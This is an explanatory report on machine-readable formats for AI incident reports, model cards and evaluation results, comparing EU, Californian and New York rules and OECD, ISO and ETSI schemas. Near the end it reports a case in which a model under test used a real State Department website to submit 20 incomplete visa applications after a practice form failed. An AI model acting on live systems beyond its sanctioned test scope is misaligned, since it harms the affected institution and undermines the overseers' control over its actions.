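# Machine-readable formats for AI incident reports, model documentation and evaluation results

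## What a machine-readable report is, and what AI developers must report

A machine-readable report is laid out so that software can find each value and its meaning without interpreting prose. Several industries already file such reports. Listed companies in many countries tag the figures in their accounts in a language called XBRL, drug makers code patients' side effects, and airlines send safety occurrences to regulators in a common format. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) also publish a good deal about their products, but mostly in web pages and PDFs that each company arranges differently. Regulators, standards bodies and researchers now propose fixed formats for these documents, modelled on those of the older industries.

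The proposals cover three kinds of report. An incident report describes an event in which an AI system led to harm; some definitions also include events that could have led to harm. The company that built the system usually writes the report, but a business that uses the system or a member of the public may also write one. The readers include regulators and researchers who look for patterns across many cases.

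Developers write model documentation as either a model card, which describes a model's purpose, training, test results and limits, or a system card, which does the same for a deployed system. The main readers are regulators, outside researchers and customers who build on the model.

Evaluation results are the scores a model achieves on tests. Developers, universities, government institutes and independent testers produce them with an evaluation harness, which is software that runs a benchmark on the model and computes the score. Buyers use the scores to choose between models, and safety staff use them to judge how dangerous a model might be. A score means little without the test settings, such as the number of attempts the tester allowed, so an evaluation record stores both.

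### One incident, written twice

An invented case shows what changes when a report becomes machine-readable. In prose, it might run like this:

> From 2 March 2026 a Belgian retailer used an updated version of SiftHire, a recruitment tool, to rank applicants for warehouse jobs. The update pushed people with foreign diplomas to the bottom of the list. By the time a recruiter noticed on 9 March, the retailer had turned down 212 of these applicants, many of whom lost a season's wages.

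The same incident as a small record in JSON, a plain-text notation that pairs names with values:

```json
{
  "report_id": "BE-2026-00417",
  "system_id": "EU-88213",
  "incident_start": "2026-03-02",
  "detected": "2026-03-09",
  "harm_type": "fundamental_rights",
  "people_affected": 212,
  "description": "Update ranked foreign diplomas last.",
  "x_lost_wages": true
}
```

Each name on the left is a field. A schema specifies a record's fields, the type of value each one takes, and which of them a reporter must fill in. A schema for this record might look like this:

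| Field | Type of value | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| report_id | Code that the authority issues | Yes |
| system_id | Code from a public register | Yes |
| incident_start, detected | Date, as year-month-day | Yes |
| harm_type | One category from a fixed list | Yes |
| people_affected | Whole number | No |
| description | Any text | Yes |

The two codes are identifiers. People may call one product "SiftHire", "Sift Hire 3" or "the screening tool", and software will treat those as three products unless the reports share a code. With the code, an analyst can find every report about the system in seconds.

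The list of permitted values for the harm field is a taxonomy, an agreed set of categories. Legislation can contain taxonomies too. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, includes a short taxonomy of AI technologies for use in designating the bodies that certify AI products. Code AIH 0203 covers systems that process text, AIH 0301 covers generative AI, and AIH 0401 covers emerging technologies that no other code covers, "including Agentic AI". A catch-all code like AIH 0401 ensures that every case has a code, but the cases it covers may have little in common.

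The description, a free-text field, holds the only account of what went wrong. To count the incidents that followed a software update, a person or a program must first read and classify every description. The last line of the record is a custom tag, which the reporter invented because there was no standard field for lost wages. If another company invents "x_income_loss" for the same thing, nothing in the records lets software match the two tags. A reporting format consists of a schema, taxonomies, identifiers and checking rules.

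Those rules allow validation, an automatic check that a report obeys its schema. A validator would reject the SiftHire record if the company had typed "9 March" as the date of detection, entered "discrimination" instead of the listed value "fundamental_rights", or left out the system's code. It would accept the record without the number of people affected, because that field is optional. A stricter validator could also compare fields and catch a detection date earlier than the incident.

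None of this tests whether the report is true. The record would still pass if 212 were changed to 12, if the company filed the case as damage to property, or if the description blamed the applicants. Only evidence from outside the record, such as the retailer's logs or a complaint, would expose these errors. The European Commission's draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), states that filing a report is not a conclusion by anyone that its content "is complete or accurate". The person who files it affirms only that the information is correct to the best of their knowledge.

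### What the law requires, and in what form

Four legal regimes oblige AI developers to report incidents, or soon will. They differ in deadlines, in form and in whether they yet apply.

| Regime | Deadline for the first report | Official form | Applies in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the gravest disruptions and infringements | Structured template, in draft | Disputed; little practical effect before December 2027 |
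| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice (most capable general-purpose models) | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by type of harm | Structured template, published | Yes |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if harm is imminent | Web portal | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | Four items fixed by statute; a state office sets up the channel | From 1 January 2027 |

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which are those used in sensitive areas such as recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, or in regulated products such as lifts and toys. *Article 73*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) to report a serious incident to the authority of the country where it happened. The report is due as soon as the provider establishes a causal link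 between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it learns of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states. To meet the deadline, a provider may send an incomplete report and finish it later.

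A serious incident directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains these terms. An incident counts as a cause if the harm would not have occurred without it, even if a person's action came in between, as when a doctor relies on a wrong analysis of a scan. Breaches of fundamental rights count only if they interfere significantly with those rights and on a large scale. One of the guidance's examples, a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender, resembles the SiftHire case.

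The template that accompanies the guidance combines structured fields with a good deal of free text. The reporter enters dates as year-month-day, marks the report as initial, follow-up or final, and gives the system's registration number in the EU database. The reporter also classifies the harm by ticking one of eight boxes, the last of which is "all other reportable incidents". A single free-text box covers what went wrong, its effects and its probable cause. Other free-text boxes hold the provider's findings on root causes and its corrective actions.

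Some of the fields would give software trouble. The format for the "date and time" of detection has no place for a time. The form has no box for a widespread infringement, which has its own two-day limit, so a program could not work out from the boxes alone which deadline applied. The spaces for a serial number, a lot number and a firmware version suit a physical device better than a chatbot. In the field labelled simply "Model", one company might enter a product line and another the language model on which its product runs. The AI template also has no glossary, whereas the European Commission notes that EU rules give banks a data glossary and detailed instructions along with standard templates for reporting computer failures.

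Neither the guidance nor the template was final in August 2026. The Act required the Commission to issue the guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission published drafts of both documents on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) consultation page. Some passages of the draft guidance have only a bracketed ellipsis where an example should be. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed both documents as drafts in *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* after the Omnibus had changed the Act's timetable.

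Sources disagree on whether Article 73 applies today. The article was due to take effect on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the Omnibus entered into force and postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the main rules on high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Article 73 is not in that chapter, and the Omnibus did not change its date. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, therefore lists the reporting duty as in force since 2 August 2026 for AI in regulated products (*Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus*). Latvijas Banka says the duty begins only in December 2027 and August 2028, along with the postponed rules.

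Digital Policy Alert seems to be legally right about the date, but the duty covers very few systems because Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is almost wholly in the postponed part. Article 111(2), as amended, matters even more. Under it, the Act applies to a high-risk system that reached the market before the Chapter III date only if the system's design changes significantly from that date on. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) A recruitment tool on sale in December 2026 would therefore fall outside Article 73 until its provider redesigned it after 2 December 2027. Latvijas Banka's dates seem to be the better guide to practice, though the Omnibus produces them indirectly.

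The duty is clearer for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, which can perform many kinds of task. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone it. The Act sets no deadline in days, but a voluntary code of practice does, and signing the code is one way for a company to demonstrate compliance. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the limits: 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harms. Signatories then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the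 incident's resolution. The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, with fields that match the code's requirements, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*.

Under the Omnibus, a company that makes both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system built on it will generally send its reports on the system to the AI Office instead of a national authority. The company would then use two different templates to report to the same office.

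In the United States, reporting duties come from state law. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers developers of "frontier" models, the largest and most capable. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it (Mondaq, *California enacts SB 53 creating new requirements for developers*), or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent harm (Fisher Phillips, *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*). The first type of incident listed in the law is unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in injury or death.

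California collects reports through a web portal. The state's emergency office, Cal OES, accepts confidential filings from developers and the public through its page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Large developers also use the page to submit summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of models. The page calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" but does not list the portal's fields. Outsiders will see little of the underlying data. From 2027 the office must publish an anonymised annual report, but the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, bars it from including anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety.

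New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 and that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules under it. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. According to IRMI, the statute requires four items in the report: the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Software could check the date and the yes-or-no answer on internal use, but the other two items are prose.

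The same laws call for model documentation. California already requires every frontier developer to publish transparency reports about its models, and New York will too, as Davis Polk's *New York joins California* notes. The EU's requirement of technical documentation for high-risk systems is in the postponed part of the Act. The Omnibus withdrew the Commission's power to impose a uniform plan for monitoring high-risk systems after sale and provided for a voluntary template by September 2027, on the ground that providers need flexibility. It also entitled bodies that protect fundamental rights to obtain documentation from market surveillance authorities in a "machine-readable format". Article 73 doesn't require such a format for the incident reports that providers send to those authorities.

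### Four questions for the evidence

Whether lawmakers should go further and prescribe full reporting formats depends on four factual questions. One is whether reports are comparable, meaning that a difference between two reports reflects a difference between the things reported. If ten providers tick "harm to a person's health" and two tick "harm to property", the totals are useful only if the providers understood the boxes the same way and reported with similar diligence.

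Companies may also game fixed fields. A company that knows which categories the regulator counts can choose the mildest one it can defend and put the more damaging details in the free text, or in a custom tag that nobody else uses. Even honest reviewers may disagree about the categories. One could file the SiftHire case under discrimination and another under software fault. If trained coders cannot agree on how to apply a taxonomy, counts based on it will mean little.

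From January 2027, if the theft of a developer's model weights leads to injuries, the developer could have to report it to New York within 72 hours, to the AI Office within 5 days and to California within 15 days (24 hours if more harm is imminent). Each report would go through a different channel and have different fields. A common format might reduce this burden by letting the company write the report once, or it might add to the burden by becoming a fourth form to fill in.

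## The incident report formats now proposed, field by field

The two formats that standards bodies are preparing for AI incident reports are both based on a document that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published in February 2025. ISO, the international standards organisation, is turning the document into a formal standard, and ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and computing, has written a schema from it. An OECD expert group discussed drafts of the document at four meetings in 2024, and business groups, trade unions and civil society bodies also commented, so its list of fields is a fair guide to what these groups could agree on.

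### The OECD's 29 criteria

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) draws on four sources: the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems; its portal on product recalls; its AI Incidents Monitor, which gathers cases from the news; and the AI Incident Database, a public archive that the Responsible AI Collaborative maintains. Together these contained 88 criteria for describing a system, a product or an incident. The OECD kept 10 because they appeared in at least three of the four sources, and added 19 that it considered essential to understanding an incident.

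The table gives all 29, with the seven required ones in bold.

| Group | Criteria, with the type of answer |
|---|---|
| Incident metadata | **Title** (text); **description** (text); **how the AI system relates to the incident** (several choices, with text); **submitter information** (text and choices); date of first known occurrence (date); countries (several choices); **supporting material** (text, links or uploads); name and version of the system (text); developer or deployer (text) |
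| Harm details | **Severity** (several choices); **type of harm** (several choices); quantification of harm (several choices); unintended or wrongful use (checkbox with short text) |
| People and planet | Affected stakeholders (several choices); adverse impact on human rights (checkbox with short text); AI principles at stake (several choices) |
| Economic context | Industry (several choices); business function (several choices); critical infrastructure (checkbox with a list); breadth of deployment (one choice) |
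| Data and input | Link to training data (checkbox with short text) |
| AI model | Link to the model (checkbox with short text); usage rights (several choices); interaction of several AI systems (checkbox with short text) |
| Task and output | Task of the system (several choices); highest level of autonomy (one choice) |
| Other | Action taken (text and choices); steps to reproduce the incident (text); additional information (text) |

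The date, country, system name, developer name, industry and affected stakeholders are all optional. This is odd because country, industry and affected stakeholders are among the ten criteria that most of the OECD's sources shared, while the submitter's details, which are compulsory, come from the supplementary nineteen. The OECD says it kept the required set small to streamline reporting. Another reason is probably practical, since anyone can use the framework and a victim often doesn't know which company's model produced a fake video.

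Incident counts still depend on the optional fields. An analyst cannot assign an undated report to a year, so an apparent rise in incidents from one year to the next might only mean that more reporters filled in the date. Without a country, a national regulator cannot tell whether a case falls under its authority. Without a system name, nobody can work out which products cause the most incidents. Even when reporters give a name, it is unreliable for this purpose because the field accepts any text instead of a shared code.

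Duplicates are a harder problem. Suppose the retailer in the SiftHire case, a rejected applicant and a newspaper reader each file a report. A program would normally match the three reports on date, country and system. If those fields are blank, it has only the titles, the descriptions and perhaps a shared link to a news story, and three people are unlikely to describe the event in the same words. The total then overstates the number of incidents, especially well-publicised ones.

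The framework has no field for an incident number, although one would help and the OECD's own monitor gives each of its cases an ID. FIRE, the financial sector's incident format, has one field for a firm's internal incident number and another for related incidents. The framework also lacks a field like the one in the European Commission's draft form that marks a report as initial, follow-up or final, so a company that updates its report may appear to have had a second incident.

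A form could reduce the damage by requiring an answer in each of these fields and accepting "unknown". Readers could then at least tell reporters who do not know the date from those who skipped the question.

Perset and colleagues expect that some authorities will make more criteria mandatory to suit their own needs. That would improve the data in those countries but make it harder to compare between countries, since a country that requires a date and a developer's name will hold different records from one that does not. The OECD sees a benefit in such variation, because studying it could show how countries perceive incidents. But if one country reports twice as many serious incidents as another, readers cannot tell from the framework alone how much of the difference comes from perception and how much from what happened.

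The closed lists also have problems. Severity runs from "hazard" through "serious hazard", "incident" and "serious incident" to "disaster", and a reporter may select several. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, so a report marked as both a hazard and a disaster makes little sense, but it would pass validation. The choices under "quantification of harm" include economic losses, deaths, injuries and the number of people affected, but the field only accepts selections, so a reporter can indicate that money was lost but can't enter an amount that software could add up.

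The list of links between system and incident is more carefully thought out. It separates direct involvement (the system was the main cause, contributed, or failed to act) from indirect involvement (overreliance and intentional misuse, human error, or failure to comply with the law), and an annex gives an example of each. But "overreliance and intentional misuse" combines two very different problems. The OECD's examples are a physician who accepts a wrong treatment suggested by a diagnostic tool and someone who uses facial recognition to watch people without their consent. Better training might prevent the first but not the second, and a regulator could not tell from a count of the category which problem was growing.

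### ISO's version: more fields, the same open questions

In spring 2025 the OECD asked the joint AI committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) to make the framework an international standard. The committee agreed, and the project became ISO/IEC 25870. Its working draft had 36 data elements in May 2026, according to *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, a slide presentation by Garris, the project's editor. The draft sorts them into administrative information, incident information, AI system information, incident analysis and "other". Incident information, which describes the harm, is the largest category.

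Garris names backward compatibility with the OECD framework as the guiding principle. This probably makes adding fields easier than making existing ones stricter. If the new standard required a date, any OECD report without one would fail validation.

The editors have also compared the draft with older reporting schemes, including the US systems for medical devices and unsafe consumer products, the EU AI Act and California's SB 53. They intend the standard to complement these schemes by adding a description of the AI system and a fuller account of the harm. A hospital could presumably file its usual report on a faulty device and attach the AI elements.

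The draft leaves five matters to others:

- how to design and run a reporting system
- who should own and operate it
- which events call for a report
- who is responsible for reporting
- to whom the report should go

These are the points on which existing laws differ most. California and New York, for example, each define a reportable event differently. An international committee could hardly overrule either state, so limiting the standard to the content of a report is sensible. However, two countries could both adopt ISO/IEC 25870 and still produce totals that can't be compared, because one collects developers' reports of deaths while the other accepts reports from anyone about any kind of incident.

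*ISO/IEC NP 25870*, a page from the British standards body BSI, gives the original proposal's title as "Common reporting framework for AI incidents" and limits its scope to incidents "that have occurred". The project's title now refers only to "data elements", but its definition of an incident has widened. The working draft defines an AI incident as an event that "results or can result in harm", and a note adds that this includes near misses. The OECD puts many such events in its separate category of hazards, so anyone who combines data from the two formats will need to use the severity field to identify these events.

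The target date for publication is 19 October 2027. In June 2026, ISO's catalogue still listed the project at stage 20.00, with a note that a working group had prepared a draft. The Serbian standards institute (ISS) entry, *ISO/IEC AWI 25870*, dates that stage to 7 July 2025, so the project had not formally advanced in about a year. The standard must go through three more rounds of drafts before it is final. The target date is still possible, but the current list of 36 elements could change a good deal before publication.

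### ETSI's version: a directory and a faulty schema

ETSI moved faster. It published two parts of its specification, TS 104 158, in March 2026 under the name AI Common Incident Expression.

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026) defines a directory record, not a format for incident reports. The record gives the location of a collection of reports, a technical specification or some other resource. Five of its seven fields are required: the format version, the resource's type, name and address, and a contact. The other two cover access restrictions and extra information. One directory can list another, so organisations can copy and synchronise directories without a central owner. ETSI took the design from the Global CVE system, a decentralised scheme for numbering software vulnerabilities.

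The directory has a reasonable purpose, since several incident databases already exist and ETSI notes that users have no common way to discover them. But each database has its own record structure, and a directory does not make their contents comparable. ETSI also left out the part of the CVE model that would help most with duplicates. Part 1 defines a unique identifier for each AI incident, but neither the directory record nor the incident report has a dedicated field for it.

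ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026) defines the report itself, which ETSI calls a "common container". The report has 30 fields: the OECD's 29, in the same order, and a version number. The version number is required, along with the seven fields that the OECD framework requires. Part 2 describes each field in prose, then sets out the whole format in an annex as a JSON Schema, a file that validators can read. ETSI labels this annex "normative", meaning binding. A second annex reprints the OECD's table, so the two formats are easy to compare.

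| Field | OECD table | ETSI's JSON annex |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Five levels, or "other" | Drops "disaster" and "other"; lists "incident" twice |
| Task of the system | Eight tasks, including "content generation", or "other" | Seven tasks; drops "content generation" and "other" |
| Type of harm | One or more of seven, or "other" | Exactly one of eight ("critical infrastructure" is now separate from "public interest") |
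| Link between system and incident | One or more of six, or "other" | Exactly one of six |
| Submitter | Role, email and affiliation as text, plus a category | One of six categories |
| Quantification of harm | Includes "number of affected stakeholders" | Replaces this with the word "quantification" |
| Questions with a checkbox and short text | Tick, then explain | An invalid mixture of true/false and text |

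The fields accept only one value because the annex's JSON Schema gives each of them the type "string", meaning a single piece of text, and a list of permitted strings. A validator would reject a report that gives two types of harm or a type that is not on the list. ETSI's prose, however, lets a reporter choose "one or more" types of harm or write in another. Both the prose and the annex are binding, but a programmer who followed one and a programmer who followed the other would build systems that could not reliably exchange reports.

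Software cannot load the annex as printed, because its lists lack five commas between items and two items lack a closing quotation mark. A program that tries will stop at the first missing comma, after "direct cause", before it can check any reports. The web addresses that should identify the schema contain the placeholder "[tbd]". One field name has an extra letter, and the required field for supporting material repeats the description of the field for the system's developer. The shorter JSON annex in Part 1 has similar faults, with a missing comma, a missing bracket and the addresses "tbd" and "tbd2".

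Apparently nobody ran the published text through a validator, which would have found the punctuation errors, and these are easy to fix. The missing categories are more serious because a validator would not detect them. "Disaster" is missing from both the prose and the annex, even though Part 1 defines an AI disaster. The version history in Part 2 lists only the original publication, V1.1.1, and no corrected version seems to have appeared.

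ETSI plans a Part 3 for security incidents. *When it comes to AI incidents*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, makes the case for it by arguing that the OECD fields omit what security teams most need to know. If people can make themselves invisible to a home security camera by altering their faces, the maker needs to know how easy the trick is, how many attackers know of it and which other products share the same components. The answers determine whether to publish a warning, which helps defenders if the weakness is widely known but may help attackers if it is obscure and the maker hasn't fixed it yet. The post proposes either adding fields for security incidents or creating a parallel process for them. It warns against requiring everyone to fill in security fields, since a report on discrimination has no attack to document.

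Part 3 does not seem to be out yet. In June 2026, the short list of standards on the responsible committee's page, ETSI's *TC SAI*, included only the first two parts. An earlier plan, which Cadzow presented in *Polish presidency AI workshop*, also included a common scoring system for incidents, but neither published part contains one.

### A deepfake romance scam in both formats

The OECD promoted its framework with a real case. *From deepfake scams to biased AI* reports that fraudsters used deepfake videos and AI-generated images to convince a woman that she was in an online relationship with the actor Brad Pitt. They first asked for small sums, and by the time she realised the truth she had given them 830,000 euros. The post dates the events only to "last year" and does not identify the country, the AI system or the developer.

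The table shows what happens when a reader of that post tries to report the case. The last column shows the result if the invalid JSON in ETSI's annex is first repaired but its lists are left unchanged.

| Field | OECD format | ETSI annex, repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Title, description, supporting material (required) | Fit | Fit |
| Link between system and incident (required) | "Overreliance and intentional misuse" and "contributing factor" | Fails with both; the reporter must drop one |
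| Submitter (required) | Email, role and "partial or substantial knowledge" of the case | Accepts "knowledgeable of the incident"; fails if the reporter adds an email address |
| Severity (required) | "Serious incident" | "Serious incident" |
| Type of harm (required) | "Economic/property" and "psychological" | Fails with both; the reporter must drop one |
| Date | Blank, since "last year" is not a date | Blank |
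| Country | Blank | Blank |
| System and developer | Blank | Blank |
| Quantification of harm | "Economic losses", with no numeric field for 830,000 euros | The same |
| Task of the system | "Content generation" | Fails; no such value |
| Business function | No suitable value except "other" | No suitable value |

The report is valid under the OECD format because all seven required fields have a value. But it cannot be used to count AI scams by year or by country, or to list the tools that fraudsters use, and the sum of money appears only in the description. Some of these gaps come from the source, since no format can supply a date that the reporter does not have, but the format also treats such a thin record as complete.

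Two valid reports could also differ on severity. One reporter might consider the loss of 830,000 euros serious harm to property, and hence a "serious incident". Another might reserve that term for harm on a larger scale and choose "incident".

The ETSI annex would reject the same report until the reporter removed accurate information. If the reporter keeps the financial harm and drops the psychological harm, any count of psychological harm will miss the case, although the OECD's post mentions the emotional toll. A worse problem is that the annex has no task category for systems that generate content, even though generated video and images made this an AI incident. The reporter can leave the field blank or choose the nearest alternative, perhaps "interaction support/chatbots". Either way, anyone using the field to track fraud with generative AI would miss a clear example.

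### Other proposals

There is less agreement outside the OECD family. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found broad support for incident reporting in the research literature, but also found that proposals differ, and sometimes conflict, in their design choices and policy goals.

One source of conflict is who will fill in the form. In *AI Incidents*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Dixon and Frase (2025) set out standard components for reports that US law would require. They favour a hybrid system of mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports, with the same components informing all three. An analyst could then study the three types of report together, but a developer has logs and test results that a member of the public will never see. If one list of fields must serve everyone, its designers have to make the technical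 fields optional, and then developers may skip them too. Perset and colleagues partly acknowledge this problem when they suggest that policymakers may want further details from "specific actors with privileged access".

*Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) instead proposes a format for AI failures in that sector alone. Agarwal and Nene hope that systematic records will reveal trends and weaknesses there. A sector format can include details that would be irrelevant elsewhere, as the security specialists want for their own field. But if every sector creates its own format, the formats will be incompatible with each other, even if each suits its subject well.

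*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposes an AI flaw report for outsiders who discover a defect in a general-purpose model and want to disclose it. A flaw need not have harmed anyone, so these reports could warn of a problem that an incident database would record only after it caused harm. Part 2 of ETSI's specification reprints the flaw report's schema beside the OECD's table, but the ETSI container takes its fields from the OECD.

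FLARE-AI, a newer system, accepts reports of flaws, vulnerabilities and incidents, and uses the reporter's first answers to determine which fields to show next. This design is meant to avoid both a single long form and many specialized ones, and reporters do not have to know which kind of problem they have found. The system then produces a machine-readable report and directs it to the right recipients. MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* explains that FLARE-AI's developers compared twelve existing systems for reporting AI flaws and found wide differences in scope, taxonomy, number of fields and policies on anonymity.

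Conditional fields of this kind could solve part of the OECD's problem. A form could require the system's version and the date from a reporter who works for the developer, without requiring either from a victim. But records from different kinds of reporter will then contain different fields, so analysts must track which questions each reporter was asked.

The draft Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) covers procedure more than fields. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations that includes Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, released the draft for comment in August 2026. The alliance's announcement, Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), describes a confidential exchange for AI security incidents and near misses. It cites the precedent of NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary, confidential reports from people in aviation.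 The exchange would notify affected organisations, look for controls that fail repeatedly, and publish advice.

SAFE covers the questions that ISO leaves open. Members would report an incident to the exchange within four business days and notify customers of a credible data exposure within 72 hours, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A preliminary public report would follow within 30 days, subject to security limits. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that participating companies would also have to preserve detailed records of what went wrong. The announcement promises structured reviews of the model, its safeguards, its tools, the monitoring and the people involved, but it does not list the fields of an incident report. The only machine-readable material it mentions is the policies and detection rules that the exchange might publish afterwards.

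NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from a workshop at the US standards agency, distinguishes information sharing, a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, from incident reporting, a formal notice to a designated authority. By these definitions, SAFE is closer to information sharing. Its confidentiality probably makes companies more willing to share embarrassing details, but outsiders would see only the exchange's conclusions and not the reports behind them, so they could not check whether its categories were applied consistently.

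In October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a voluntary pilot for reporting AI failures and near misses across borders. It would start with shared incident categories and secure reporting. Finland and Norway said expert talks would follow but gave no timetable (EconoTimes, *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports*, 2026).

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that preceded similar plans in the United States. A model that Anthropic was testing failed to load a practice copy of a government form, found the real one on a State Department website and used it to submit 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised.

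The case would test any of these formats. The OECD's definitions cover a "series of events", so Anthropic could file one report with a date in May. But the 29 criteria don't rule out filing two, one for each month, or twenty, and the total for the year would depend on that choice. A White House task force has since put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for AI companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to the federal government.

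## Formats for model documentation and evaluation results

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed model cards at a time when developers often released models with very little information about where they worked well and where they failed. The proposed card is a one- to two-page document with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that affect performance (such as the group a person belongs to), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations.

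Mitchell and colleagues hoped that people would use model cards to compare models, but they didn't define a schema with value types or lists of permitted values, and a card's sections "may be tailored" to the model and its readers. Developers can describe intended uses as broadly or narrowly as they like. A simple program can't tell, as a person can, that "labels images" covers more than "recognises plants in the Pacific Northwest".

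The loose format probably helped model cards spread, since developers could adopt them without changing much. Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI all publish them. But the cards vary so much in structure that Mehraj, Cao and colleagues proposed a unified template in *AI Model Cards*, as a step towards cards that software could interpret.

### From headings to fields

Hugging Face, a company that runs a very large public repository of models, made part of the card machine-readable. Its cards have a header in YAML, a plain-text notation similar to JSON, above ordinary prose. Hugging Face's *Building a model card* gives this header as an example:

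```yaml
language: fr
license: mit
datasets:
- oscar
```

From these lines, the site's software identifies the model's language as French, its licence as MIT and its training dataset as Oscar. Other fields link a model to the one its developer started from, so a user who learns of a flaw in a base model can look for models derived from it. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, developers may also add custom tags, such as "finance". The header mostly covers what a visitor needs to search the site, while the prose below it covers intended uses, limitations and biases.

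The header can also hold test scores, but the older format for them mixes settings with names. In one example, the metric "AI2 Reasoning Challenge (25-Shot)" has a score of 64.59. A program must parse the metric's name to find that the prompt included 25 worked examples.

A newer format, which Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* describes as a work in progress, stores each score in a separate file and requires only the dataset, the task and the value. The test setup goes into an optional free-text note, such as "no-tools". The page's two sample files give values of 20.90 and 0.412, apparently a percentage and a fraction, but neither file has a field for the scale. The format does go beyond validation in one way. Evaluations that ran on Hugging Face's own computing service with a particular harness get a "verified" badge, which ties the score to an actual run.

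CycloneDX is a software security standard for inventories that list a product's components, so that its owner can find, say, every program that contains a faulty library. Version 1.5 added machine-learning models (Doerrfeld, 2023, *Leading SBOM Standard CycloneDX Now Incorporates Machine Learning*). The CycloneDX model-card object derives mainly from the schema of the TensorFlow Model Card Toolkit, according to the documentation of SBoM, a software library for such inventories.

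CycloneDX's *AI models and model cards* illustrates the object with an invented text-to-speech model. The record names the older model that the developer built on and points to a separate entry for the training data. It gives a word error rate of 3.2% on general English, with a confidence interval of 3.0% to 3.5%. Software can use all of this, but it must first strip the percent signs because the example stores the figures as text.

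The limitations are harder to use, since each is a sentence in a labelled field. A program can find the sentence about weak performance in languages other than English and identify it as a limitation, but it can't determine how far performance falls or whether another model's limitation is worse. The card is also recommended rather than compulsory, since MetaCPAN's *SBOM::CycloneDX::Component::ModelCard* states that it "SHOULD" accompany every machine-learning model, and "SHOULD" in technical standards marks a recommendation.

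SPDX, a rival inventory standard from the Linux Foundation, added an AI profile with version 3.0 in 2024. The profile uses fixed choices for more of the model card. Developers rate a model's safety risk as serious, high, medium or low. They answer "yes", "no" or "no assertion" (no statement either way) about the use of sensitive personal information. Limitations and training details remain free text.

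*AI Cards*, a 2024 proposal by Golpayegani and colleagues, is based on the documentation that the EU AI Act requires. Each card describes a whole AI system, including its purpose, its risks and the measures against them, in a visual summary for people and a matching machine-readable file. The file uses shared vocabularies in which every term has its own web address. If two companies use the same address for "discrimination", software can identify it as the same term, though the companies may still disagree about which cases count as discrimination.

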